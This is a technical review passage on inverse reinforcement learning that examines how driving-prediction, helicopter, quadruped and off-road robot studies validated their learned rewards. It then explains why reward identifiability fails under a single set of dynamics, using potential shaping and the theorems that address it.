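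Google's aim was to predict routes, and it learned a reward mostly for computational reasons. A navigation policy has to specify an action at every junction for every destination, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of road segments. A reward needs only one number per turn, whatever the destination. The program can calculate those numbers in advance, store them and run a fast search when someone asks for directions. This is good evidence for part of Ng and Russell's claim, because the reward is more compact than the policy and carries over to new destinations.

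Judging IRL by imitation also treats the reward as a component of a prediction system. Barnes and colleagues note in a footnote that their problem reduces to supervised classification, in which each possible route is a class and the driver's route is the correct label. IRL does this classification without listing every route. On that description, a reward with a corrected gate in it is a better reward, and a better account of the travellers' wishes matters only if it raises the score.

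### Forecasting other cars

Self-driving cars need to forecast what nearby vehicles will do over the next few seconds, and IRL is one way to do it. In *GoIRL*, Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested their method on two public datasets of urban driving, Argoverse and nuScenes. The method had to use two seconds of a vehicle's movement to predict the next three seconds in Argoverse and the next six in nuScenes. The Argoverse test set has 78,143 sequences.

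Their program places a grid over the scene, and a neural network assigns a reward to each cell. The maximum entropy method turns these rewards into a policy for moving across the grid. The program samples 600 rough plans from that policy, and further networks turn them into smooth curves. It then groups the curves into six forecasts, and a final step adjusts these forecasts using finer details of the road. The researchers trained these later networks directly on recorded trajectories, with ordinary supervised learning.

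The score on Argoverse depends mainly on the best of the six forecasts. The endpoint of GoIRL's best forecast was on average 1.17 metres from the true endpoint, against 1.22 metres for Pei and colleagues' supervised baseline. In 12.0% of the scenes, none of the six endpoints came within two metres of the true one. On the official ranking measure, which also accounts for the confidence given to the best forecast, a combination of several GoIRL models scored 1.695, where lower is better. That beat most of the models in their comparison, but two scored slightly better, at 1.693 and 1.682. On nuScenes, the average error of the best of five forecasts was 0.86 metres, compared with 1.45 for an earlier IRL-based method.

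Those results show that GoIRL is a competitive forecaster. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of its reward, because several steps separate the reward from the forecasts being scored. The supervised networks that come after the reward can compensate for some of its faults, and the scores don't reflect any merits that leave the predicted endpoint unchanged.

Pei and colleagues claim that the reward helps the program generalise. They argue that a program with a reward can replan when the situation changes, while behavioural cloning struggles. To demonstrate this, they mark part of the road in a recorded scene as undrivable. GoIRL's forecasts then take another route, while the supervised baseline's forecasts still pass through the closed area.

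This experiment suits the argument because the map has changed and the program has to compute a new plan from a new grid of rewards. However, the evidence consists of pictures of a few scenes, with no count of how often the forecasts adapted correctly and no recordings of real drivers facing those barricades for comparison. The experiment also compares GoIRL with only one other model, and the two differ in more than their use of a reward. The pictures are good enough to justify running the experiment on a thousand scenes.

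Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *EscIRL* that IRL-based methods often struggle to generalise, and they present their own as a remedy. It learns a range of specialised rewards by contrasting demonstrations from different traffic scenarios, then refines the contrasting sets over repeated rounds. In the abstract, they report that it beats the leading neural-network and IRL methods by 41.3% on average on two multi-scenario datasets, CitySim and INTERACTION. They also claim that it generalises better than neural-network methods while using only a small fraction of the data.

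These papers use "generalisation" to mean different things. Ziebart and colleagues meant other road networks, Barnes and colleagues meant other destinations and cities, Pei and colleagues meant a closed stretch of road, and Wang and colleagues meant new driving scenarios. These are all useful, but none involves optimising the same reward for a vehicle that handles differently, as the car loaded with bricks would require. Google used separate datasets for cars and two-wheelers and did not report trying the car reward on a scooter. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, since people on scooters may want different things from people in cars.

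### A driver model that crashes

In all of these studies, the researchers at least compared their predictions with real driving. Some of the best-known work on self-driving cars did not include this comparison. Sadigh and colleagues built a controller for an automated car that predicts how a human driver will respond to the car and plans accordingly. It models the driver as maximising a reward learned by IRL. They tested the controller with people steering cars in a simulation seen from above.

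Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, asked whether the driver model inside the controller behaved like a real driver. They knew of no earlier study that had checked an IRL-based model of this kind against natural traffic. Schwarting and colleagues had trained a similar model on recordings of real traffic but reported only its mean squared error, in supplementary material.

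The study used drone recordings of German highways, so the drivers were not performing for an experimenter. The first 57 recordings contained 5,581 single lane changes to the left. The study excluded lane changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it's free, and the model has no term for obeying that rule.

They rebuilt Sadigh and colleagues' reward with its four features:

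- keeping to a preferred speed, which they took to be the driver's highest recorded speed
- staying near the centre of a lane
- staying on the road
- keeping away from other vehicles, with a cost that is highest at the other vehicle's centre and fades with distance

The researchers fixed the shapes of these features in advance and used IRL to find the four weights. They fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, as if each came from a different driver. Then they put each simulated driver back in the scene it had learned from, at the same starting position and with perfect knowledge of what every neighbouring vehicle would do. This made the test very easy, and the researchers call it a best-case scenario.

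The fitting procedure failed for 2,302 of the 5,581 lane changes. In nearly all of these cases, it was pushing the weight on the speed term above zero, which would mean the driver enjoyed being away from their preferred speed. This is possibly because a driver in traffic spends much of the time below their own top speed, and the procedure treats this as a goal.

The other 3,279 simulated drivers behaved as follows. Every one of the human drivers had changed lanes without crashing or leaving the road.

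| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, like the human | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane behind another vehicle | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If failed fits count as failures, the model chose the right manoeuvre in under 24% of the original lane changes. Even the lane changes it got right were not very humanlike. The simulated drivers changed lanes with an average time gap of 0.85 seconds to the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans. They were also closing on that vehicle much faster. At the moment of the lane change, the average closing rates would have led to a collision in roughly two seconds for the model and five for the humans if both vehicles had kept their speed.

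Siebinga and colleagues examined some of the failures by hand and found two main causes. One was the planning horizon, which was only a fifth of a second. A person may squeeze into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck further ahead. A planner that looks only a fifth of a second ahead can't take that benefit into account, whatever its weights.

The other cause is an interaction between the features and the fitting. Suppose a driver moves into the left lane fairly close to another car. The collision feature has a fixed shape, under which this is a move from a low-cost area to a high-cost one. The four features can explain the move only if the driver doesn't mind being near other cars, so the program gives collisions a low weight. The simulated driver then has no reason to leave the right lane, where the cost is still a little lower. It stays there, catches up with the vehicle in front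 and hits it, because the low weight means a collision adds little to the total cost.

A person changed lanes, quite possibly to avoid the car ahead, and the program inferred that they cared very little about collisions. Siebinga and colleagues point out that, with the same flawed features, hand-picked weights would probably have done less damage than weights fitted to real behaviour, because the simulated driver would only have changed lanes at the wrong moment.

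A standard measure of accuracy, such as average position error, could have missed much of this. If a driver passes a car in the next lane with half a metre to spare, a model that places the driver 0.6 metres closer to that car predicts a crash. But if that error lasts for one second of a 14-second recording and the rest of the prediction is perfect, the average error is only about four centimetres. Another model that places the driver ten metres too far back on an empty road for the whole recording has an average error of ten metres, yet it predicts no crash.

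Distance measures count errors in all directions and at all moments equally, but a collision depends on small differences in particular places. Argoverse's two-metre threshold has the same weakness, since two metres sideways is about the width of a car. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend sorting predictions by manoeuvre first, then looking at distances and timings only within each group.

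Their results have limits too. Each set of weights came from a single lane change, although they argue that more data would not help much when the features are at fault. They kept the five-step planning horizon from the earlier work, but their recordings had 25 frames a second, so the horizon was very short. They also fitted the weights as if drivers controlled their speed directly, then had the simulated drivers control acceleration. That mismatch could explain some of the bad driving.

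They don't claim to have refuted IRL, or even to have shown that Sadigh and colleagues' controller would be unsafe. They expect similar problems in other models that use distance-based collision features, and recommend testing models with different features separately. One possible replacement is the time left before a collision, which is closer to what research on human drivers measures.

The table below sets the studies side by side.

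| Study | Data | Features or reward | Measure and result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziebart and colleagues | 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers; 7,403 test trips | 22 road and turn totals | 78.79% of distance matched, against 72.38% for the fastest route | Held-out trips with varied destinations on the same road network |
| Abbeel and colleagues (parking) | Three styles, five demonstrations each | Seven cost terms, with constraints on the weights | Comparison with the demonstration left out | Held-out demonstrations, same car |
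| Barnes and colleagues | Two weeks of Google Maps trips | Road features, a neural network and one number per road segment | 49.58% exact matches, against 42.83% for the tuned baseline | Held-out trips on the same map, plus transfer between five places |
| Pei and colleagues | Argoverse and nuScenes | Neural network giving a reward to each grid cell | Best of six endpoints 1.17 m off on Argoverse, against 1.22 m for the baseline | Held-out trajectories, plus a few pictured scenes with a closed road |
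| Wang and colleagues | CitySim and INTERACTION | Several specialised rewards | 41.3% average improvement over rival methods | Trajectory prediction on multi-scenario data |
| Siebinga and colleagues | 5,581 lane changes on German highways | Speed, lane, road edge and distance to other vehicles | Right manoeuvre in 40.2% of the 3,279 fitted cases | Match to the expert in the training scene |

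## How were robot papers validated?

Most of the driving studies scored a model on how well it predicted what a driver did. Robot researchers could also check whether the machine completed its task. A helicopter that crashed, for example, had failed regardless of whom it was imitating. Some researchers also tested their robots on terrain that was not in the training data. These tests are harder than matching a recorded drive, but their value as evidence about a learned reward depends on how much of that reward came from the expert. Much of the reward used for the aerobatic helicopters did not.

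### A helicopter with hand-picked weights

Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, taught a 13-pound radio-controlled helicopter to perform a forward flip, a sideways roll and two "funnels", in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with either its nose or its tail pointing at the centre.

Their reward penalised 24 features, each a squared quantity. These measured the helicopter's deviation from its target position, speed and orientation, the size of the control inputs, sudden changes in those inputs, and errors that built up over time. The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm to find the weight of each feature.

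Abbeel and colleagues found that the weights the algorithm tries along the way, which do no harm on a simulated highway, were "often unsafe to fly" on a real helicopter. They therefore chose the weights by hand, looking after each attempt for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and adjusting the weights on those features. They describe this as following "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the algorithm.

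For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour finding reward weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in their simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which didn't happen in the pilot's flips, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls. The same weights worked for the roll.

In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter completed twelve circuits with a typical (root mean square) position error of 1.5 metres. The researchers say an expert pilot can keep this up for one or two circuits at most. The experiment shows that a reward of this form can produce expert flying. But people chose the reward's weights, which counts slightly against the 2004 algorithm as a way of finding such a reward.

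### Learning where to fly

Four years later, in the better-known *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng had the program learn the path that the helicopter should follow. Such a path is hard to write by hand because the helicopter must be physically able to fly it. They had repeatedly tried and failed to write one for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum.

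Their procedure has five steps:

1. Record 20 minutes of varied flying and fit a rough model of the helicopter's dynamics.
2. Have the pilot perform the manoeuvre about ten times, and keep the best five or so.
3. Estimate the single trajectory that the pilot was aiming for in all of them.
4. Use the same demonstrations to make the dynamics model more accurate near that trajectory.
5. Choose a reward that penalises departures from the trajectory, compute a controller for it and fly.

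For step 3, the program treats each demonstration as a noisy, time-stretched copy of a hidden trajectory. It alternates between lining up the copies in time and estimating the trajectory, which also has to agree roughly with the dynamics model. Averaging the demonstrations would not work, because the pilot flies each attempt at a slightly different pace and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The researchers also added their own advice, such as that a good flip stays in one place.

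In its basic form, the reward at time t is

$$r_t = -(s_t - s^*_t)^\top Q\,(s_t - s^*_t) - u_t^\top R\,u_t$$

Here s is the helicopter's state, s\* is the target state and u is the list of control inputs. Q and R are tables of penalties. The program learns s\* from the pilot, and the researchers choose Q and R. (Their full version also penalises sudden control changes and accumulated errors.)

The target therefore comes from the demonstrations, but the researchers set the trade-offs, which the 2004 algorithm was supposed to learn. One section of the paper is titled "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations", but the discussion of related work contrasts the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward function "rather than a trajectory". Both descriptions are defensible, since the target is part of the reward. Still, anyone citing the helicopters as a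 case of IRL recovering a pilot's reward should know that the penalties did not come from the pilot.

Abbeel and colleagues also report that a fairly wide range of penalties worked well. They think this is because the learned target was already close to something the helicopter could fly. This is useful to an engineer, but it means that a successful flight is weak evidence about which penalties were right.

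On the helicopter's first attempt at a long aerobatic routine, its typical position error was 3.29 metres. Adding data from its own flights to the dynamics model reduced the error to 1.75 metres. During rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the earlier controller with a hand-written target. The tic-toc manoeuvre worked on the first attempt. The pilot agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations, so the method does more than replay them.

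For most manoeuvres, the researchers plot a representative flight and don't say how many times they attempted it. The exception is the autorotation landing, an emergency procedure for engine failure. As the helicopter falls, air rushing past the blades keeps the rotor turning, and the pilot uses that spin at the last moment to soften the landing. The helicopter made 25 of these landings, all gentle and without damage.

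Cutting the engine power changes the physics, because the rotor speed then depends on the airflow. For unpowered flight, the researchers recorded new demonstrations, fitted a new dynamics model and set new targets, rather than optimising a reward taken from powered flight. During the glide, the targets were a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions a minute, a forward speed of 8 metres a second and a downward speed of 5 metres a second. From a height of nine metres, the helicopter followed the pilot's best demonstration of slowing down for the landing. In the last half metre, the target was to stay level and still while settling.

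The researchers slowed that best demonstration down before using it, so that the helicopter would have no forward speed at the end. A note explains that the safest landing was different for the pilot and the helicopter. The pilot judged height better than the helicopter's sensors did, so he preferred to come in fast and time the final manoeuvre precisely. The helicopter measured rotor speed better than he could, so it needed less forward speed in reserve.

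The pilot approached fast because that way of landing safely suited his eyesight. A program that copied him would have treated the speed as part of the goal. The researchers avoided this because they already knew what he wanted.

The researchers went further beyond the demonstrations with "chaos", a maneuver in which the helicopter flips over and over while spinning rapidly. The pilot had demonstrated only ordinary flips. The researchers designed a controller that ignored which way the nose was pointing, then commanded a spin of 320 degrees a second. The task was new, but they specified the spin themselves.

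The researchers had two models of helicopter, weighing 5.10 and 4.85 kilograms, but do not report learning a manoeuvre on one and flying it on the other. They say the program can handle modest changes to the aircraft by updating its dynamics model from new flight data, which is plausible. After a larger change, such as hanging a heavy load from the helicopter, the old target might no longer be flyable. The penalties would then matter much more, because they determine which departures from the target are acceptable. The researchers' experience supports this worry, because with hand-written targets they often could not find such a wide range of penalties that worked.

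### Ten minutes of advice for a walking robot

The quadruped study comes closer to learning a reward's trade-offs from a person. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng worked on getting LittleDog, a small four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, to cross boards of rough terrain. To demonstrate a full crossing, a person would have had to choose a good position for every footstep.

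One planner chooses a rough path for the robot's body, and another chooses footsteps along that path. Both use the same set of reward weights. The features include the slope and roughness of the ground near each foot, a foot's distance from the desired centre of the body, and the size of the triangle formed by the three feet on the ground.

A person could then give advice separately to each planner. For the body, the expert drew a path across the training board, and the program looked for weights under which this path beat the alternatives. For the feet, the expert looked for places where the robot had stepped badly and pointed out a better foothold. Each correction gives a set of inequalities:

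$$w \cdot \phi(s') \ge w \cdot \phi(s'') + 1 - \xi$$

Here s′ is the position after the step the expert recommended, and s″ is any other position the robot could have reached. The weights w should make s′ better than s″ by a clear margin. Because the expert may make mistakes, the slack ξ allows exceptions, with a penalty.

Asking an expert which of two positions is better gives more direct evidence about a reward than recording a drive, because the program doesn't have to work out whether some later benefit explains the expert's choice. The whole training set was one path and 20 footsteps, and took about ten minutes to collect.

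Kolter and colleagues then put the robot on a second, significantly harder board. These are its crossing times on both:

| Advice used in training | Training board | Harder test board |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.03 s | 35.25 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.46 s | 45.70 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| None | 40.25 s | Fell |

On the training board, the robot with footstep advice alone was only 2.4 seconds slower than the robot with both kinds of advice. On the test board it was more than ten seconds slower, because it took a very roundabout route. A test on the training board alone could therefore easily have missed the difference between the two sets of weights. The robot with no training crossed the training board but not the test board.

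This is a proper test on a new task, because the planners worked out new paths and footsteps from weights learned elsewhere and were scored on crossing time, which doesn't depend on resembling the expert. The test's main weakness is that the paper doesn't give the number of crossings for each entry, so a two-second gap could be luck. The falls are harder to dismiss as luck. Before this project, the researchers had spent several weeks tuning a controller by hand, and none of their attempts was significantly better than the one trained in ten minutes.

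LittleDog had the same legs on both boards, so the test didn't examine whether the weights would suit a different body. The planner would adjust to some differences automatically, because it rejects footholds that the robot can't reach and movements in which a leg would hit an obstacle. But the weights set how much a wide stance is worth compared with flat ground, and the right balance could be different for a heavier robot or one with longer legs.

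Kolter and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward. They divided a grid of 111 by 111 squares into 100 rooms, chose the weights of 40 features at random and tested each learned policy on 25 new grids. As in the 2004 grid experiment, they scored each policy by how far it fell short of the best possible return. Their two-level method did better than ordinary apprenticeship learning with little training data and worse with a lot. They do not report how close the learned weights came to the true ones.

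### The cost of driving through a bush

Crusher, an off-road vehicle developed at Carnegie Mellon University, could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner needed a cost for every patch of ground to decide, for example, how far to drive through vegetation to avoid a small ditch. Engineers had been adjusting those costs for more than three years, making 145 changes to the structure of the cost function for the onboard sensors and over 300 to its parameters.

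Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, tried learning the costs from human examples instead. Their program looks for a cost function that makes the expert's route the lowest-cost one available to the planner.

Costs for satellite images were learned first, from routes that an expert had drawn on a map. At one site of about 60 square kilometres, the learned costs were compared with hand-made ones on routes drawn by a team member who had not worked on either. The learned costs reproduced these routes with 23% less error. At a smaller site, the expert drew the training routes in 12 minutes, while making the costs by hand took an hour. The learned costs again had the lower error (0.43 against 0.56).

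Crusher also drove the same course at each of two sites, once with the learned map and once with the hand-made one. With the learned map it took slightly longer routes, but the total terrain cost was 23% lower at the first site and 15% lower at the second. A separate hand-made cost function in the vehicle's onboard sensing system calculated these totals, which was a good choice because the learned map was not used to evaluate its own routes.

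Silver and colleagues ran a simulation in which they could have compared learned costs with true ones. They wrote down an arbitrary cost function, generated routes from it and trained on those routes. Performance on held-out routes improved with more training routes, and they explain that each route brings the learned function closer to the desired one. That may be true, but they measured only performance on the routes.

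The larger experiment used the onboard sensors. Three operators drove Crusher by remote control, producing about three kilometres of demonstrations. The researchers trained several cost functions on these demonstrations and compared them with the hand-made one.

Crusher had two planners. A "global" planner found a route to the goal without considering how sharply the vehicle could turn. A "local" planner considered a small number of short movements the vehicle could make. The researchers trained one cost function with the global planner and two with the local planner. For one of those two, they first adjusted the demonstrations to movements the local planner could reproduce. Then they ran each cost function on the vehicle for 295 trips between waypoints, covering more than 150 kilometres in all.

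| Cost function | Average commanded speed | Safety stops per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 3.24 m/s | 0.027 |
| Learned with the global planner | 3.34 m/s | 0.054 |
| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 m/s | 0.034 |
| Learned with the local planner, adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 m/s | 0.030 |

The stop rates correspond to about 8, 16, 10 and 9 stops. The last cost function, learned from a few hours of demonstrations, was therefore about as safe as the one tuned over three years, and a little faster.

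The cost function learned with the global planner led to twice as many safety stops as the hand-made one, a statistically significant difference. It was learned from the same kind of human driving and ran on the same vehicle. But the vehicle's movements now depended on the local planner, which needs higher costs before it will swerve. A planner that can include sharp turns in its paths will go around a bush even if driving through it would add only a little cost.

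Unlike a driver's dislike of bushes, the learned cost of a bush depended on the vehicle's software. It was whatever number made a particular planner behave like the driver, much as Google's learned rewards made up for mistakes in the map. Silver and colleagues say they designed the method to recreate the expert's behaviour with the specific sensing and planning systems used in training.

This mismatch is the closest thing in these robot papers to a test with changed dynamics, because the two planners make different assumptions about how the vehicle can move, although the vehicle stayed the same. The local planner also uses a cruder search, so limits on turning may explain only part of the extra stops.

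Some of the training data didn't fit any consistent cost function. For example, a driver might head straight for a dead end, see it and turn around. The program can identify such moments as outliers and drop them. In one test, it dropped about a tenth of a drive, and its predictions on separate drives improved slightly. Dropping these moments is sensible if the aim is good navigation, but they deserve a closer look if the aim is to find out what the driver wanted, because they show where the model of the driver is wrong.

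Safety was also hard to score. The cost functions were being tested, so none of them could serve as the measure. The researchers recorded measurements such as speed, motor current and suspension movement, but did not combine them into one number because that would have required hand-tuned weights, "the very problem this work seeks a solution to". Abbeel and Ng had faced a similar problem with their five driving styles.

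Terrain costs describe where to drive but not how. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012), in *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, extended the approach to preferences between manoeuvres. They compared it with hand tuning, in simulation and on a real vehicle, and reported better driving with less of the expert's time.

Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, also reports field tests with several robots and takes them as evidence that the algorithms could suit a wide variety of future machines. This claim is about the algorithms, so it could be true even if every new robot needed its own demonstrations and cost function.

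### Crowds, dishes and a table of tests

Henry and colleagues (2010) used IRL to navigate simulated crowds, and Kretzschmar and colleagues (2016) used it to model how pedestrians make room for each other so that a robot could do the same. In *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), Finn, Levine and Abbeel trained neural networks as cost functions for a real robot arm, which put dishes in a rack and poured from one cup into another. With a neural network, the designer doesn't have to choose features by hand, but many more cost functions can fit the same demonstrations.

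The table covers the helicopter, quadruped and Crusher experiments. None of the researchers altered the machine and then optimised the reward they had already learned for the altered version. Others have since run this test on simulated robots.

| Study | What the expert provided | What the researchers provided | Result | What changed at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and colleagues, flips and funnels | Recorded flights | 24 features, their weights and the target path | Twelve funnel circuits with 1.5 m position error | Nothing deliberate; same helicopter and manoeuvres |
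| Abbeel and colleagues, aerobatics | About ten flights per manoeuvre | Penalties for leaving the target path, plus advice about its shape | Position error of 1.75 m on a full routine after further learning | Mostly nothing; "chaos" added a spin to demonstrated flips |
| Abbeel and colleagues, engine-off landings | Recorded landings | Glide and touchdown targets, a slowed-down approach and the penalties | 25 safe landings in 25 attempts | Nothing relative to the demonstrated landings |
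| Kolter and colleagues | One path and 20 footstep corrections | Terrain and stance features, limits on leg movement | 35.25 s on the test board; no number of trials given | Harder terrain, same robot |
| Silver and colleagues, satellite maps | Routes drawn on a map | Image features | Terrain cost 23% and 15% lower than with hand-made maps, one pair of runs per site | New routes, same vehicle |
| Silver and colleagues, onboard sensors | About 3 km of remote-controlled driving | Sensor features and the two planners | 0.030 safety stops per trip for the best learned version, 0.027 for the hand-made one; 295 trips each | New routes; for one cost function, a different planner from the one used in training |

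## How can a wrong reward imitate the expert perfectly?

Crusher's learned terrain costs led to twice as many safety stops when a different planner used them. A test under the training conditions can miss this kind of fault completely, because a wrong reward can produce exactly the right behaviour there. As Skalse explains, a person can have several reasons for doing the same thing. A driver approaching a junction illustrates this.

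### One junction, two road surfaces

The driver can brake early or late. Braking early always stops the car before the line but carries a penalty of 1 for the lost time. Braking late carries no penalty unless the car overruns the line, in which case the penalty is w. On a dry road the risk of an overrun is 0.02, so the expected penalty for braking late is 0.02w, and an optimal driver brakes late for any w below 50. On ice the risk is 0.5, so an optimal driver brakes early for any w above 2.

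Suppose the true penalty is 10. On a dry road, braking late loses 0.2 reward on average, so the expert always does it. An IRL program that returns w = 0 matches the expert on every dry trip, including held-out ones, and its policy gets exactly the expert's score on them under the true reward. On ice, the policy still brakes late and loses 5 on average, while the expert brakes early and loses 1, so the policy does worse than the expert by an average of 4 per approach.

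Some wrong values of w do less damage, and how much an error matters depends on where someone uses the reward next. A recovered penalty of 30 is three times the true value, but it still correctly makes the car brake early on ice. It also makes the car brake early on a wet road with a risk of 0.05, which is a mistake because braking early lowers the true reward by 1, while braking late would lower it by only 0.5 on average.

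### A driver who varies

An expert who always brakes late reveals only that w is below 50. A less consistent driver reveals more. Suppose the log-odds of braking late (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of braking early) equal the difference in value between the two options. With c for the cost of braking early and p for the risk of an overrun,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{early})} = c - p\,w$$

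With c = 1 and w = 10, the log-odds on a dry road are 0.8, and the driver brakes late 69% of the time. A program with enough dry trips can now measure the 0.8 itself. But that gives it one equation for two unknowns, and many pairs of c and w satisfy it:

| Cost of braking early | Overrun penalty | Late on a dry road (risk 0.02) | Late on a steep hill (risk 0.1) | Late on ice (risk 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
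| 1 (true) | 10 (true) | 69% | 50% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1.2 | 20 | 69% | 31% | 0.02% |

A million more dry trips would measure the 69% very precisely but would not favour any row, because any given dry record is equally likely under all three. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that some changes to a reward do not affect the best policy under given dynamics, so no number of trajectories from those dynamics can detect them.

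The same driver's behavior on ice gives the second equation needed to find c and w. If the driver brakes late on 1.8% of icy approaches, then c − 0.5w = −4, and the two equations together give c = 1 and w = 10. This assumes that the driver knows how slippery the ice is.

### Potential shaping

The tied rows are an example of potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by taking action a:

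$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential works like altitude. Without discounting, the extra reward adds a fixed amount for every metre the driver climbs and subtracts the same amount for every metre descended. All routes from the same start to the same finish have the same net climb, so their totals change by the same amount and the best route stays the best. With discounting, each step's +γΦ(s′) cancels the next step's −Φ. Over an endless trip, only the −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change it.

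At the junction there are three states: approaching, stopped safely and over the line. Give them potentials of −0.2, 0 and −10, and ignore discounting over a few seconds. The driver pays the true penalty of 10 once the car is over the line. On a dry road, shaping changes the average rewards as follows:

- Braking early goes from −1 to −1 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.8.
- Braking late goes from 0 to 0 + 0.02 × (−10) + 0.2 = 0.
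- Being over the line goes from −10 to −10 + 10 = 0.

The result is the row with a cost of 0.8 and no overrun penalty.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that this accounts for all the ambiguity when the expert maximises return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). For such an expert, the log-odds rule extends to any number of states and actions. With the size of the bonus set to 1, it becomes

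$$\log \pi(a|s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the best achievable return from s, including the bonus, and P gives the probabilities of the next states. V satisfies an equation of its own, which makes the action probabilities add up to 1:

$$e^{V(s)} = \sum_a \exp\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big)$$

Rearranging the first formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

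$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

An observer who knows the policy perfectly knows π but not V. The theorem is that any function V will do. Pick one, define r by the last formula, and check what an expert with that reward would do:

1. Adding the discounted average of V over the next states to r leaves log π(a|s) + V(s).
2. Exponentiating this and summing over the actions gives e to the power V(s), because the probabilities in π add up to 1. So the chosen V satisfies the equation for the best achievable return.
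3. No other function satisfies it. If two did, the largest gap between them would be at most γ times itself, and γ is less than 1, so the gap would be zero.
4. Putting V and r back into the first formula gives π.

So every choice of V gives a reward that produces the same policy in every state, including states the expert never visited. Conversely, any reward that produces π must have this form, where V is the best return achievable under that reward.

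Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k entries. The policy fixes only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that leaves 100 of the 400 entries free. One of these 100 degrees of freedom is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes the policy.

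Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward for an action the logarithm of its probability. Anyone with a cloned policy can write down this reward without inferring any goals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard form of IRL, when it searches over rewards of this kind, is equivalent to behavioural cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood. The resulting reward transfers no better than the cloned policy. At the junction, it is −0.37 for braking late and −1.17 for braking early, a difference of 0.8, so a planner that optimises it will brake late 69% of the time on any surface.

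### Why ice breaks the tie

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. That seems to contradict the junction example, where the shaped reward fails on ice.

The 1999 result is about rewards that depend on the actual next state, but an IRL program often returns one number for each state and action, and that number already contains an average over what happened next. At the junction, the shaped reward for braking late is 0 because the average includes a 2% chance of going over the line. On ice the chance is 50%, so the same shaping would make the number −4.8, but the program's table still has 0.

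A table with separate entries for each outcome could avoid this. Late braking would earn −9.8 when the car goes over the line and +0.2 when it doesn't. These rewards average 0 on a dry road and −4.8 on ice, so the car would brake correctly on both. But a program couldn't infer them from dry-road data alone, because 0 and 0, or any other pair with the same dry-road average, would fit that data equally well.

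Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules predicts behavior poorly under the new policy. To predict how traders will respond to a new tax on share trading, for example, a forecaster needs to know what they want as well as how they trade now.

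### What the theorems require

The ice example suggests resolving the ambiguity by observing an expert pursue the same reward under two sets of dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains their condition in terms of shaping. If some change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is potential shaping in both environments, the expert behaves the same way with or without it, and the reward stays ambiguous. If no such change exists, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

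The two experts can differ in their discount rates instead of their dynamics. Reward shaping depends on the discount factor γ, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect a patient driver's choices may alter an impatient driver's.

The condition is hard to check in the form that Cao and colleagues gave it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For n states and actions a₁ to aₖ, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

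$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

Each T is a table of transition probabilities for one action in one environment. Combinations of the left-hand columns give every possible shaping in environment 1, and combinations of the right-hand columns do the same for environment 2. The rank is the number of independent columns. It can't reach 2n, because adding a constant to the reward counts as shaping in both environments. A rank of 2n − 1 means the two environments have no other shaping in common.

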